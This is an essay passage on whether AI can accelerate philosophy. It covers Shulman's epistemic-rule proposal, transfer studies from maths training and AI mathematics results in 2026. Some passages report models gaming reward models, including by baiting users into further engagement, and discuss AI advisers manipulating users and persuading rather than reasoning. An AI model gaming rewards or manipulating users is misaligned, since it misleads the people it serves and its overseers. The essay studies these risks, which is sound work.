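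The Aristotle story shows that his ideas are still worth discussing, but it doesn't show that philosophers have learned nothing since. He would understand much less in a class on modern logic. Dietrich accepts that today's metaphysicians use logics that Aristotle couldn't have imagined, but he dismisses this as keeping up to date. He counts as progress only theories that most philosophers accept as true, which leaves out negative results such as Gettier's. He also concedes that his own explanation is philosophy and that nobody will ever know whether it is right, so it is a poor basis for a confident prediction about AI.

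### When several causes combine

Chalmers suspects that several explanations are partly right, and that a full account would describe both what is distinctive about philosophical questions and why human minds or institutions deal with them badly. The Los Thunderlads blog post *Philosophy and Progress* reports that the philosopher Chris Daly similarly blames several interacting causes. Daly finds it too convenient to say that philosophers can do everything else their work involves but can't solve philosophical problems.

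If the causes combine, removing one may do little by itself. Suppose people settle a dispute only if someone thinks of the right argument, someone develops it, and opponents accept its premises. If each has an independent 10% chance, the chance of settling the dispute is 0.1%. An adviser that made the first two certain would raise it a hundredfold, to 10%, but nine disputes in ten would remain open. Philosophy could therefore speed up far more than chemistry in relative terms even if most of its big questions remained unanswered.

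Observations of how advisers perform could help to show which causes matter most, though some results would fit more than one explanation.

| Explanation | Predicted gain from AI | What would count as evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| Human brains are poorly suited to philosophy | Very large, if AI reasons better than people do | More capable AIs find answers that philosophers accept once they see them |
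| Some answers are closed to human minds | Large for AI, perhaps small for human understanding | AIs with very different designs agree on answers that people can't grasp even after long study |
| Solved problems become sciences | Possibly large, but mostly credited to other fields | People settle many questions from a fixed list, while philosophy departments disagree as much as before |
| Too little work or poor incentives | Large at first, then diminishing | Extra AI labour produces answers even when the AI is no better than a good philosopher |
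| Opponents can reject the premises | Better arguments, but little convergence | Undecided readers change their minds, while committed opponents reject a premise |
| There are no facts to find | Small, apart from showing that a question has no answer | Capable AIs with different training keep disagreeing, however long they reason |
| The facts depend on our attitudes | Large for finding out what each person would endorse | AIs correctly predict what people accept after independent reflection, and the answers differ between people |
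| Progress hasn't been slow (Stoljar) | Useful, but a smaller multiple | Historians find that many old problems, as first stated, now have accepted solutions |
| There has never been any progress (Dietrich) | None | Even very capable AIs produce new terms and theories but no answers that most of them accept |

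## Whether good reasoning carries over to questions nobody can check

Under several of these explanations, AI could do much better than philosophers have, but only if developers can build an AI that reasons well about philosophy. They can train AI to reason well about mathematics or forecasting because they can reward it for being right. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Wiblin suggests that they might then have to hope this skill carries over to philosophy. When skill learned on one kind of question improves answers to another kind, it is called transfer. Optimists and pessimists about AI philosophy disagree most about transfer.

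When employers hire someone from another field, they expect that person's reasoning skills to carry over. A bank that hires a physicist to model share prices can see within a few years whether they did, but nobody can check an AI's view of free will this way.

### Shulman's proposal

Shulman wants a procedure that gives people grounds to expect that good reasoning will carry over to questions nobody can check. The procedure relies on epistemic rules, which are explicit rules of good reasoning written in ordinary language.

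1. People write several small sets of rules. One rule might tell the AI to ask whether the same evidence would look as convincing if it favoured the other political party. Another might tell it to work out what every reasonable way of analysing the data would show.
2. Developers train an AI to follow each set. A second AI compares pairs of answers and picks the one that follows the rules better. Anthropic already uses a method like this to make its models follow written principles.
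3. Researchers score each AI on questions with known answers.
4. They try to break the best sets by rewarding an AI for slipping false conclusions past the rules while obeying all of them.
5. They apply the sets that survive to questions without known answers.

Shulman wants the rule sets to be as small and simple as possible. A long enough set could contain the answers to all the test questions and score perfectly without any good reasoning.

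Bentham's Bulldog calls this arguably the most promising plan for AI philosophy. He suggests that the sets might differ in how much weight they give to intuitions, whether they prefer simple theories to ones that fit the data closely, and whether they trust judgements about particular cases or general principles.

The fourth step could help with Dai's worry that AIs will become better at persuading people than at making progress. But researchers can carry it out only where they already know which conclusions are false, so rules that stop an AI from lying about chemistry might still fail to stop it from making a bad argument about personal identity.

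### Evidence from Registered Reports

Shulman cites scientific publishing as evidence that explicit rules can make a large difference. Journals usually see a study's results before deciding whether to publish it, which encourages p-hacking. For a Registered Report, researchers submit their plan before they collect the data, and the journal decides from the plan alone whether to publish the study, whatever the results. Shulman says that these studies replicate about as often as their statistics imply they should, while roughly half of studies in prestigious journals replicate.

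He also mentions fields that have raised their standard for a positive result. They used to accept a result that chance alone would produce 1 time in 20, and now the odds must be no higher than 1 in 20 million. If researchers test 1,000 false hypotheses under the old standard, about 50 will pass by luck. Under the new one, the chance that even one passes is about 1 in 20,000.

Encouragingly, these rules worked without researchers having to become any cleverer. Scientists who volunteer for Registered Reports may be more careful than average, though, so the rule may account for only part of the improvement. Shulman also allows that if every journal adopted Registered Reports, some people might switch to inventing data, which he thinks is now much rarer than p-hacking.

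A philosopher could adopt a similar rule by writing down her verdict on a thought experiment before working out which theory it favours, which would make it harder to fit her intuitions to her theory. But other people couldn't check her verdict by repeating the thought experiment, as they can check a study's result by rerunning the study. Registered Reports are good evidence that rules improve reasoning about data, but they don't show whether the improvement carries over to questions nobody can check.

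### Questions that were open in 1900

Shulman proposes testing whether good reasoning carries over by using questions that were once open but that people have since answered. He asks whether an AI that followed the rules, given only what people knew in 1900, could have forecast quantum mechanics. Physicists then had careful measurements of the light from hot objects that their theories couldn't explain, but they lacked most of the experiments that later made quantum mechanics hard to doubt. An AI that thought it fairly likely that energy comes in fixed amounts would have reasoned well from thin evidence, as philosophers have to do.

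A modern AI's training data already covers quantum mechanics, so the AI would be recalling the answer instead of forecasting it. Developers would have to train a new AI only on texts from before 1900, and far fewer of those exist than modern AIs are trained on.

Shulman also points out that history provides few independent questions. If developers adjust an AI until it gets quantum mechanics right, they also give it strong hints about nuclear weapons, so a forecast about nuclear weapons is no longer an independent test. An AI could practise on the love lives of 100 million people, which are mostly independent, but only on a limited number of scientific revolutions.

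The value of the test also depends on how closely the old questions resemble philosophy. Whether atoms exist may be a better test than quantum mechanics, because the physicist and philosopher Ernst Mach doubted atoms partly on philosophical grounds. Later experiments persuaded most of the doubters.

Ethics has no equivalent test. Researchers could ask whether an AI that had read only the books of 1700 would condemn slavery, but they would be grading its answer by today's moral opinions. Few people doubt today's opinion about slavery, but on less settled questions the same test would reward rules of reasoning for leading to whatever people now believe.

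### Choosing the best of ten rule sets

How much the plan achieves depends on the correlation between a rule set's performance on checkable questions and its performance on uncheckable ones. At a correlation of 1, the sets would rank in the same order on both kinds of question, while at 0, a set's performance on one kind would not help predict its performance on the other.

Suppose researchers test ten rule sets whose scores on checkable questions follow a bell curve. The best of the ten will on average score about 1.54 standard deviations above the mean (a standard deviation is a typical distance from the average). If the correlation is ρ, the winner's expected advantage on uncheckable questions is

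1.54 × ρ

standard deviations. To see what this means for accuracy, suppose that the sets would lead to the right answer on 60% of uncheckable questions on average, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points.

| Correlation | Expected gain on uncheckable questions | Expected accuracy | Chance that the winner beats the average set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.23 standard deviations | 66.2% | about 95% |
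| 0.5 | 0.77 | 63.8% | about 80% |
| 0.1 | 0.15 | 60.8% | about 56% |
| −0.3 | −0.46 | 57.7% | about 32% |

The plan works well if the correlation is 0.8, but at 0.1 it is little better than picking a set at random. If the correlation were negative, because the habits that help on checkable questions mislead people on the others, ignoring the test would work better.

Testing more rule sets doesn't help much when the correlation is low. The best of 1,000 would score about 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, but with a correlation of 0.1 the expected gain would be only 0.32. Picking the best of ten sets at a correlation of 0.8 would gain about four times as much. AI can easily write more rule sets, but that doesn't raise the correlation.

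Nobody knows the correlation, and researchers can estimate it only from questions that were once open and later settled. Ten sets would be far too few. If the correlation across them were 0.5, the true figure could plausibly be from about −0.2 to 0.86. A hundred sets would narrow that range to 0.34 to 0.63.

The shortage of historical questions is harder to fix. With 40 questions, luck would typically move a set's score by about 8 percentage points, more than the 5 points by which the sets really differ. A true correlation of 0.8 would then look like about 0.4.

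The estimate would probably also be too optimistic, because it would be based only on questions that people were able to settle. Free will may have stayed open because it is a different kind of question from whether atoms exist. A high correlation on settled questions would be evidence for transfer, but that evidence would be strongest for the open questions most like them.

### Philosophical skill as a by-product

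Developers may not need a special plan to make AIs good at philosophy. Bentham's Bulldog suggests that philosophical skill could be a by-product of general intelligence, as it seems to have been in people. Reasoning helped our ancestors survive, and their descendants used the same ability to do philosophy, even though evolution never selected for correct answers to Newcomb's problem. Developers want AIs to think clearly about important subjects, which is much closer to philosophical skill than what evolution selected for.

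The comparison with evolution makes it plausible that an AI could learn to do philosophy without special training, but it gives weaker support to the idea that the AI would find the answers. Humans are the only minds known to have learned philosophy this way, and they still divide three ways on ethics. Bentham's Bulldog replies that people do know some difficult philosophical truths, such as that logical positivism is false. (Logical positivists held that a claim about the world is meaningful only if someone could in principle verify it.) That may be right, but Bentham's Bulldog is still unsure whether a general superintelligence would be superhuman at philosophy.

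An AI might also lack experiences that people draw on in philosophy. If it has never felt pain, it may be unable to see why pain is bad. Bentham's Bulldog answers that AIs pick up many human intuitions from human writing, and that people could build conscious AIs if philosophy requires consciousness. The first answer shows only that an AI would repeat our judgement about pain. The second would require people to know which AIs are conscious, which is an unsolved philosophical problem.

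### AIs that grade their successors

Bentham's Bulldog also proposes using each generation of AIs to grade the next. Human philosophers would start by grading AIs on the quality of their reasoning, and developers would use the grades to make AIs that reason somewhat better than most philosophers. Those AIs would grade the next generation, and so on. The graders are supposed to reward skill regardless of whether they agree with the conclusion, although a bad enough conclusion, such as that the Earth is flat, suggests that the reasoning went wrong.

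Small errors could build up from one generation to the next. Suppose each generation's standard for good philosophy has a 0.95 correlation with the previous one, and each generation's errors are independent. After ten generations, the correlation with the original standard is 0.95<sup>10</sup>, or about 0.60. With a correlation of 0.99 at each step, it would still be about 0.90. Some of the change might be improvement, since the human standard is presumably flawed, but people would struggle to tell improvement from drift. Including some checkable questions at every stage would reveal a general decline in reasoning, but not a gradual shift toward one moral theory.

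Rewarding skill alone also does little to favour one conclusion over another. In an experiment for *MoReBench*, a test of moral reasoning in AI models (Chiu et al., 2025), experts wrote high-quality arguments for opposite conclusions about 30 moral dilemmas. An AI judge scored the arguments against lists of what good reasoning should include, and the two sides averaged 0.53 and 0.55, a difference well within chance. Chiu and colleagues wanted the test to be neutral in this way, but graders like these could reward an AI for arguing well on either side and never push it towards the right one.

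Bentham's Bulldog expects that enough skill would eventually reveal the answer, just as competence in biology lets people see that the theory of evolution is true. The comparison is imperfect because biologists could check their theory against fossils.

### Ability and disposition

An AI that can reason in a way people would endorse may still not do so. Researchers who work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, therefore separate the ability to do philosophy well from the disposition to do it. Much of philosophy involves extending familiar ideas to unfamiliar cases, such as deciding whether medical experiments on pigs are cruel. A very capable AI could probably predict how thoughtful people would extend these ideas, but getting it to extend them the same way in its own answers looks harder.

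There may be only a few good ways to predict whether a bridge will stand, and any intelligent species might discover them, so rewarding an AI for correct predictions pushes it towards them. But the way people extend moral ideas may be partly peculiar to humans, or even to particular groups of humans, and rewarding an AI for accuracy in chemistry doesn't push it towards extending moral ideas in the same way.

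Manipulation is an important example for an AI adviser. The ordinary idea of manipulation comes from dealings between people of roughly similar ability, so someone has to decide what counts as manipulation when the adviser understands its users far better than they understand themselves. There may be no objectively correct way to extend the idea, but people could still care a great deal about which way the AI chose.

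Shulman's rules partly help with disposition, because someone can check whether an AI followed them in reaching its view on free will, even though nobody can check whether that view is right. The rules may still fail to capture what people would endorse, and nobody can tell from good forecasts whether they do.

### Different habits for different questions

Bentham's Bulldog raises the possibility that good reasoning about checkable questions mostly means finding simple theories that fit the data, while good reasoning about moral questions, which can't be checked, depends on having the right intuitions to begin with.

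Choosing rules by their scores has a related problem. Suppose two rule sets differ only in that under one the AI trusts intuitions about particular moral cases, and under the other it trusts general moral principles. Both will probably forecast recessions equally well, because forecasting recessions doesn't use either rule. Their scores then won't show which set is better, but the difference could determine whether the AI becomes a utilitarian.

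Mathematics provides a little evidence on rules like these. Frege's system relied on a general principle that seemed obvious, roughly that for every property there is a collection of all the things that have it. Russell refuted it with a single counterexample. Rules telling an AI to distrust attractive general principles would have correctly led it to doubt this one. But whether moral principles fail in the same way is another question about transfer.

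Some reasoning habits should carry over. Using a word in two senses or counting the same evidence twice is as bad in ethics as in chemistry. Rules that catch such mistakes would remove many bad arguments from philosophy. They would help less in choosing between premises, and if Chalmers is right, disagreement over premises keeps most of the big questions open.

### Experiments with mathematics and code

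Since 2025, several groups have trained AI models on mathematics and measured how the training affected their performance in other subjects. These groups used models much weaker than today's best and didn't compare sets of epistemic rules.

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained two versions of Qwen3-14B, a mid-sized model, on mathematics alone. They rewarded one version for correct answers to practice problems and trained the other to copy worked solutions from a larger model. The table gives average scores, in per cent, on three groups of four tests each.

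| Tests | Before training | After training with rewards | After copying solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 53.8 | 49.8 |
| Other reasoning, such as science, code and planning | 30.2 | 51.0 | 45.3 |
| Tasks that need little reasoning | 45.7 | 53.2 | 21.1 |

(For other reasoning after training with rewards, Huan and colleagues print an average of 60.0, but the four scores they list average 51.0.)

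The rewarded model improved in every group, although it was trained only on mathematics. The copying model improved on other reasoning but lost more than half its score on the simpler tasks. Huan and colleagues also examined more than 20 existing models and found that, in most of those that were good at mathematics, the gains had not carried over to other subjects. The gains carried over better in models trained with rewards than in models trained by copying.

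The length of the reasoning seems to matter too. *Does Learning Mathematical Problem-Solving Generalize to Broader Reasoning?* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared five kinds of mathematical training. Models trained on short worked solutions often became worse at other kinds of reasoning. A model trained on just 817 problems with long, self-checking solutions scored 10.2% higher on graduate-level science questions and 11.8% higher on logic questions than it had before the training. It also began to reason at greater length in other subjects.

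However, higher scores don't always mean better reasoning. In *Limits of Generalization in RLVR*, Alam and Rastogi (2025) trained models to schedule activities and to find the longest rising sequence in a list of numbers, two kinds of puzzle with a single best answer. Scores went up, but often because the training had reinforced superficial shortcuts for these puzzles, which would be no use in ethics.

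Huan and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues used only tests with set answers, so they measured transfer from one checkable subject to another. Results on open-ended tasks have been worse. In *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025) compared small models on three tests of chat and one of creative writing. Four models trained for mathematics averaged between 8.2 and 37.4 points, while four that had practised on ordinary requests, with a reward model scoring their answers, averaged between 42.4 and 54.1. Three of the four mathematical models scored below the standard chat model of the same family and size. Some of the mathematical models had learned by copying, which may explain part of the gap.

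*Where and What to Reward?* (2026) is the closest experiment to this question, and it varied the practice tasks and the kind of reward separately. Transfer ran mainly from open-ended tasks to checkable ones. Models that practised on chat with a reward model improved at mathematics and code nearly as much as models that trained on mathematics with an automatic test. Gains on open-ended tasks required a reward model, and they grew as the practice tasks became more open-ended. With an automatic test, those gains levelled off whatever the practice tasks were. But the models answered without extended thinking, and Zhou and colleagues suspect that extended thinking is what carries over.

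Training on mathematics alone therefore seems unlikely to make an AI good at open-ended work. The implications for philosophy are less clear, because open-ended tests measure which answers a judge prefers, and those may not be the true ones. Bhaskar and colleagues tested whether their models would exploit flaws in the reward. Models that answered directly exploited them with surface features such as bullet lists, while models that thought first used methods that were harder to spot, such as baiting users into further engagement.

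### Mathematical skill and moral reasoning

Chiu and colleagues come closest to measuring the correlation in the ten-rule-set example, although they compared AI models rather than rules. They had 53 experts in moral philosophy write 23,018 criteria for good reasoning about 1,000 dilemmas. An AI judge checked how many of the criteria each model's written thinking met on 500 of the dilemmas. The models' scores correlated only weakly (−0.245 to 0.216) with their results on tests of mathematics, code and general reasoning, and with their popularity among users.

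This is only weak evidence against transfer. Chiu and colleagues report results for just 14 models, so the measured correlation of 0.216 is compatible with a true one anywhere from about −0.36 to 0.67. Companies that keep their models private also tend to release only summaries of the models' thinking, so the judge may have seen less of it. That may explain some of the gap between Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was known for its mathematics but met 26.9% of the criteria for logical reasoning, and the much smaller Qwen3-30B, which met 64.7%.

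Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, argue that the test understates what the models can do. They gave the models the experts' task of listing what a good analysis should include. On 100 dilemmas, the lists from three leading models covered 83.6% to 89.0% of what the experts had written, compared with 68.2% to 71.9% for the models' ordinary answers. They also found that 44% of the experts' lists broke the test's own requirement that criteria be general. Rewriting those lists raised the models' scores by 18.4 points on average.

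Zhu and Lazar make a good case that the original scores were too low, but their own measure can't show whether mathematical skill helps, because weak and strong models score almost the same on it. LLaMA 3.1 8B, a small and much older model, covered 86.2% of the experts' points, and GPT-5.4 covered 88.0%. Either nearly every language model can list moral considerations, or the grading was lenient. They accept that listing considerations is a different task from organising them into a good answer.

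### Coherence from different starting points

An AI could reason well and still reach wrong conclusions because of the beliefs it started with. In population ethics, one AI might make its beliefs consistent by accepting the Repugnant Conclusion, and another by denying that extra lives barely worth living improve a world, depending on which intuition each held most firmly. Both could have perfect records in chemistry, and more reflection wouldn't necessarily lead them to agree.

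Bentham's Bulldog hopes that training for superintelligence would also improve an AI's starting intuitions. People often neglect the scale of a problem because they can't picture it. A superintelligent AI presumably wouldn't, so it might well have better intuitions about worlds with billions of people. But removing known biases improves only the intuitions that come from them. If someone believes that equality matters for its own sake, forecasting tests can't show whether that belief is a bias or an insight.

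Bentham's Bulldog also suggests combining the views of the AIs with the best rule sets, so that the peculiarities of any one set do less damage. This would reduce independent errors, but not errors that all the AIs shared.

### Agreement among AIs

Shulman expects AIs trained to predict the world accurately to agree on many disputed questions, even if their trainers belong to different parties, countries and religions, just as scientists of every religion agree about when the dinosaurs lived. Bentham's Bulldog would trust AIs on subjects where different models and methods agree, and be less confident where they don't.

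Agreement among AIs, like agreement among human judges, is worth less if they could all be wrong for the same reason. Suppose five AIs each have a 70% chance of being right on a yes-or-no question that starts at even odds, and all five say yes. If their errors are independent, the probability that yes is correct is about 98.6%. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that some shared influence, such as the same training text, determined all five answers, and that this influence is also right 70% of the time. The probability falls to about 87%. If the chance of a shared influence is 50%, it falls to about 74%, only slightly above the 70% from asking one AI.

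Scientists of different religions agree about dinosaurs because they study the same rocks, which don't depend on anyone's religion, whereas AIs that agreed about free will would mostly have read the same books. Chiu and colleagues found signs of a shared slant when they tested how well models reason within particular moral theories. The models averaged 65.9% with Kant's ethics and 64.8% with utilitarianism, but 58.0% with virtue ethics and 56.7% with contractarianism, which treats morality as a bargain between self-interested people. Chiu and colleagues suggest that the amount of academic writing about each theory, or how developers train models, could explain the pattern. The scores measure how well models apply a theory, not whether they believe it, but the same influences could lead AIs from rival companies to favour the same view.

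Developers could make agreement among AIs more informative by training them on different texts, giving them different rules and starting them from opposed views. If AIs that began by disagreeing about free will reached the same answer, that would be better evidence than if they had agreed from the start. Their agreement still wouldn't rule out a mistake common to all human writing on the subject.

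Researchers can measure part of this risk by giving AIs only the earlier evidence on questions that people have since settled. If the AIs were unanimous on 100 such questions and wrong on 25 of them, their unanimous answers to similar open questions would deserve about 75% confidence. If equally capable AIs followed the same well-tested rules and still disagreed about ethics, those rules would not be enough to settle the disagreement.

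## What AI has done so far in mathematics, chemistry, forecasting and philosophy

AI systems already do research in several fields, and their record offers some evidence about which kinds of field gain most. The fields differ in whether progress needs experiments and whether people can check the answers. Mathematicians need no experiments and can check a proof. Chemists need experiments, and use them to check their answers. Philosophers mostly need no experiments, but they mostly can't check their answers. Forecasters are in between, because they can't hurry events but eventually learn whether they were right.

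The three expectations about where AI will help most predict different things for these fields.

| Field | If AI helps most where people reason badly | If AI helps most where nobody needs experiments | If AI helps most where people can check answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Smaller gains | Larger gains | Larger gains |
| Chemistry | Smaller | Smaller | Larger, though tests are slow |
| Forecasting | Larger | Medium, since events take time | Larger, though tests are slow |
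| Philosophy | Larger | Larger | Smaller |

Mathematics and philosophy are the most useful pair to compare. If only experiments held fields back, the two should speed up about equally. Philosophy should speed up more if bad reasoning matters most, and mathematics should if being able to check answers matters most. The first column is the least certain. Mathematicians rarely believe a false theorem because it suits them, but they have left many questions open, so they may have plenty of headroom in Wiblin's broader sense.

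### Mathematics since October 2025

In October 2025, Kevin Weil, a manager at OpenAI, claimed that the company's GPT-5 model had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, quickly objected that "open" there meant only that he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had done a useful literature search, finding published solutions that Bloom had missed, but it hadn't solved any of the problems itself.

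Less than a year later, OpenAI announced ten solutions that did seem to be new. On 1 August 2026, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) reported that an internal version of Astra, the company's next large model, had solved ten problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. Nobody had made progress on the main question in any of them for at least a decade. OpenAI said it had spent less than $2,000 on each. Willison pointed out that the company didn't say how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on and failed to solve. If nine attempts failed for each one that worked, each solution would have cost up to $20,000, which is still cheap for a result nobody had found in a decade.

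In September, OpenAI published a solution to a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for moving fluids always have well-behaved solutions. The problem is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a $1 million prize. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that the model took about 88 hours to find the solution and another 17 to write it in a form a computer could check. Two mathematicians who had been working on the problem, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, alleged that OpenAI had used their data and ideas. OpenAI denies this.

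The largest release came on 6 October, when OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts from an unreleased model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems and mostly used one fixed procedure. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's premium chatbot. OpenAI had turned to harder problems because its models were already scoring near the top on its existing mathematics tests.

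The manuscripts form 372 families, each with a main result and sometimes consequences or alternative proofs. Dividing 372 by 4,000 gives about 9%, which is not a reliable success rate for the model because one family may answer several problems. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* also notes that OpenAI published only the results it judged significant enough. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, wants the company to also publish the problems that the model failed to solve.

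One of the manuscripts claims to prove the Unique Games Conjecture. As the computer scientist Scott Aaronson explains in *The Mathocalypse* (2026), a correct proof would show that, for many optimisation problems, it is extremely hard to get even slightly better approximations than existing methods give. Aaronson's wife had worked towards a proof for as long as he had known her.

OpenAI announced three more results on 26 October. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, one extends the Kakeya conjecture, about how little space a thin needle needs to point in every direction, from three dimensions to any number. Another disproves the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjectured limit on how fast any algorithm can solve certain logical puzzles. The third is a claim that Yang–Mills theory, part of the standard physics of particles, has a sound mathematical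 basis.

Researchers then announced several more results in November:

- On 8 November, Aaronson described an AI proof of a conjecture that he and Andris Ambainis had posed in 2009. Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, says that it rules out a kind of quantum speed-up that most experts already doubted. An earlier attempt at a proof, in 2019, had turned out to be wrong.
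- On 20 November, Alpöge announced that he and Anthropic's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. The proof runs to 17.4 million lines of computer code, as Aaronson reports in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).
- On 23 November, Anthropic and OpenAI each published a proof of a conjecture from 1979 called VP ≠ VNP. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, explains that it concerns two ways of turning a square grid of numbers into a single number. Computers can work out one of them, the determinant, efficiently. The proofs say that no similarly efficient method exists for the other, the permanent.
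- On 24 November, OpenAI claimed to have found how quickly the work of multiplying two such grids must grow with their size. Kasanmascheff, in *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication*, reports that for grids with n rows and columns, the best possible method would need roughly n<sup>2.25</sup> steps, compared with n<sup>3</sup> for the textbook method.

The prize problems give a very rough idea of the speed-up. The Clay Mathematics Institute chose the seven problems in 2000, and by the end of 2025 mathematicians had solved one. If the proofs for Navier–Stokes and Riemann both hold up, and the Navier–Stokes case counts as a full solution, AI systems helped solve two more in the first eleven months of 2026. That would be more than 50 times the earlier rate. Three problems are far too few for a reliable figure, but the gain is hard to reconcile with the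 idea that AI will do little for fields that are already doing well.

People also contributed to some of these results. Zvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* quotes the announcement, in which Alpöge says that he found the right setting for combining two ideas, one of them itself new, and that Claude far outpaced him near the end. OpenAI's 722 manuscripts seem to have needed less guidance. Several mathematicians suspect that the model posed some of the questions itself, because nobody at OpenAI was likely to have thought of questions so specialised or so contrary to expert opinion.

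### Expert opinion before the proofs

Two of the results contradict what many experts believed. Computer scientists had long assumed that the Exponential Time Hypothesis was true, and hundreds of papers rely on it, according to SMARTmania's *Umělá inteligence prý vyvrátila klíčovou hypotézu z roku 1999*. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, recalls colleagues who were extremely confident that the best exponent for multiplying grids of numbers was 2, but if OpenAI is right, it is 2.25.

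Mathematicians reason carefully about proofs, but they held these beliefs without proof. Most of the other famous conjectures turned out as experts had expected, so their hunches were better than chance. Still, if experts in such a rigorous field can be confidently wrong about what they haven't proved, philosophers may often be wrong too, and they seldom get a proof that would correct them. This gives some support to the headroom argument for philosophy. It also shows that even mathematicians had more to correct than the table's first column suggests.

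### How far people have checked the proofs

Much of the confidence in these results comes from Lean, a programming language in which people or AIs write proofs that a computer can check at every step. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) and Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) describe how much of this checking had been done for some of the results by late November.

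| Result | State of checking | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes | Lean proof, but it doesn't match the written paper | Hindustan Times |
| The 372 families | About 42% of the main results have a Lean proof | Infobae |
| Exponential Time Hypothesis | Lean proof; two of the hypothesis's authors are studying the result but don't certify it | SMARTmania |
| Yang–Mills theory | 1,147-page proof, which OpenAI has shown only to selected physicists | Hindustan Times |
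| Riemann hypothesis | Lean proof, which Lean users say they have verified | Zvi |
| VP ≠ VNP | Two Lean proofs; Anthropic's passed three separate checking programs, but no full human review is on record | Root.cz |
| Multiplying grids of numbers | Lean proof of the main claim | Root.cz |

If each family has one main result, about 156 of the 372 have a Lean proof and 216 don't. Sutherland expects most of the results to be right or fixable, but expects errors, possibly serious, in some of those without a Lean proof. If nine in ten of those 216 are right, about 22 are wrong, and mathematicians will have to find out which.

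OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 mathematics manuscripts within a day of releasing them, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction used in the other two. OpenAI also revised 14 more manuscripts. Infobae credits outside experts with finding the sign error, while OpenAI says it found the problems in an internal audit. A claimed result in mathematics can sometimes be refuted within a day, whereas philosophers still defend both sides of Newcomb's problem after half a century.

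A computer can confirm that the steps in a Lean proof follow from one another, but people still have to check whether the code gives the same argument as the paper. A team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge found that the Lean code for Navier–Stokes, which had passed the computer's check, doesn't correspond to the proof in OpenAI's paper. Hansen thinks the code probably contains a correct solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

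Someone also has to check that the theorem stated in the code is the one people care about. This is much easier than reading the whole proof, because the statement is usually far shorter. For the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematician could check the statement and leave most of the 17.4 million lines to the computer.

Lean can also settle disagreements between AIs. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, called one of the high-profile results "a serious hallucination" when its mathematician author asked about it. Either the paper or GPT-5.6 Sol must be wrong, and a formal proof could show which. Similarly, Kasanmascheff reports that the mathematician Zhi-Wei Sun claims the exponent for multiplying grids of numbers is exactly 2. Sun and OpenAI can't both be right, so at least one of the proofs must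 contain a mistake that someone can look for. If two AIs disagreed about free will, people could compare their arguments but would have no procedure guaranteed to find the mistake.

RBC-Ukraine's *Прорив після 47 років пошуків* reports that two companies used AI to prove VP ≠ VNP about six hours apart, by partly different methods. Agreement between AIs might be the best evidence available in philosophy, but mathematicians have little need for it because one correct proof is enough.

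### Chemistry and biology

Chemists and biologists also have impressive results with AI, but these mostly concern one step of a project. *AI in Science* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2025), a chapter for the National Bureau of Economic Research, an American research organisation, describes several. Its leading example is AlphaFold. Another is an AI search through a large set of compounds that found a possible new antibiotic against *Acinetobacter baumannii*, a particularly hard-to-treat bacterium.

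Agrawal and colleagues use a simple model to explain why AI helps with such searches. Suppose a chemist is looking for a molecule that sticks to a certain protein. An AI that has learned from earlier molecules suggests candidates, and each has a probability γ of working. The chemist will need about

1/γ

tests on average before one succeeds. If γ is 1 in 10,000, that means 10,000 tests, and if a better AI raises it to 1 in 100, it means 100. Chemists can choose from more than 10<sup>60</sup> possible compounds, so even an AI that is usually wrong can save them an enormous amount of work.

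But the chemist still has to make and test those 100 molecules. A laboratory that can run 100 tests a day would finish in a day, while one that needs a week to make each molecule would take almost two years. OpenAI's model formalised and verified its Navier–Stokes proof in 17 hours, which would be very quick for a chemist. Agrawal and colleagues note that materials scientists in particular have few measurements to learn from, and that making and measuring new materials is expensive.

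The best measurement for laboratory work still comes from Adesiji and colleagues, who found a median sixfold reduction in experiments. Forecasts for whole fields vary widely. Agrawal and colleagues think AI could perhaps double productivity in data-rich fields such as biology if scientists also invest in better data and in models they can interpret. Amodei's guess is about tenfold. Agrawal and colleagues also quote the economist Daron Acemoglu, who thought in 2024 that large-scale scientific advances like AlphaFold were unlikely within ten years.

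Chemistry's record fits the idea that the need for experiments slows progress. Chemists, like mathematicians, can check their answers, but AI has not yet produced anything in chemistry on the scale of the October mathematics release. Some of the difference may come from companies' choices, since a company can publish a proof without building a laboratory.

### Forecasting

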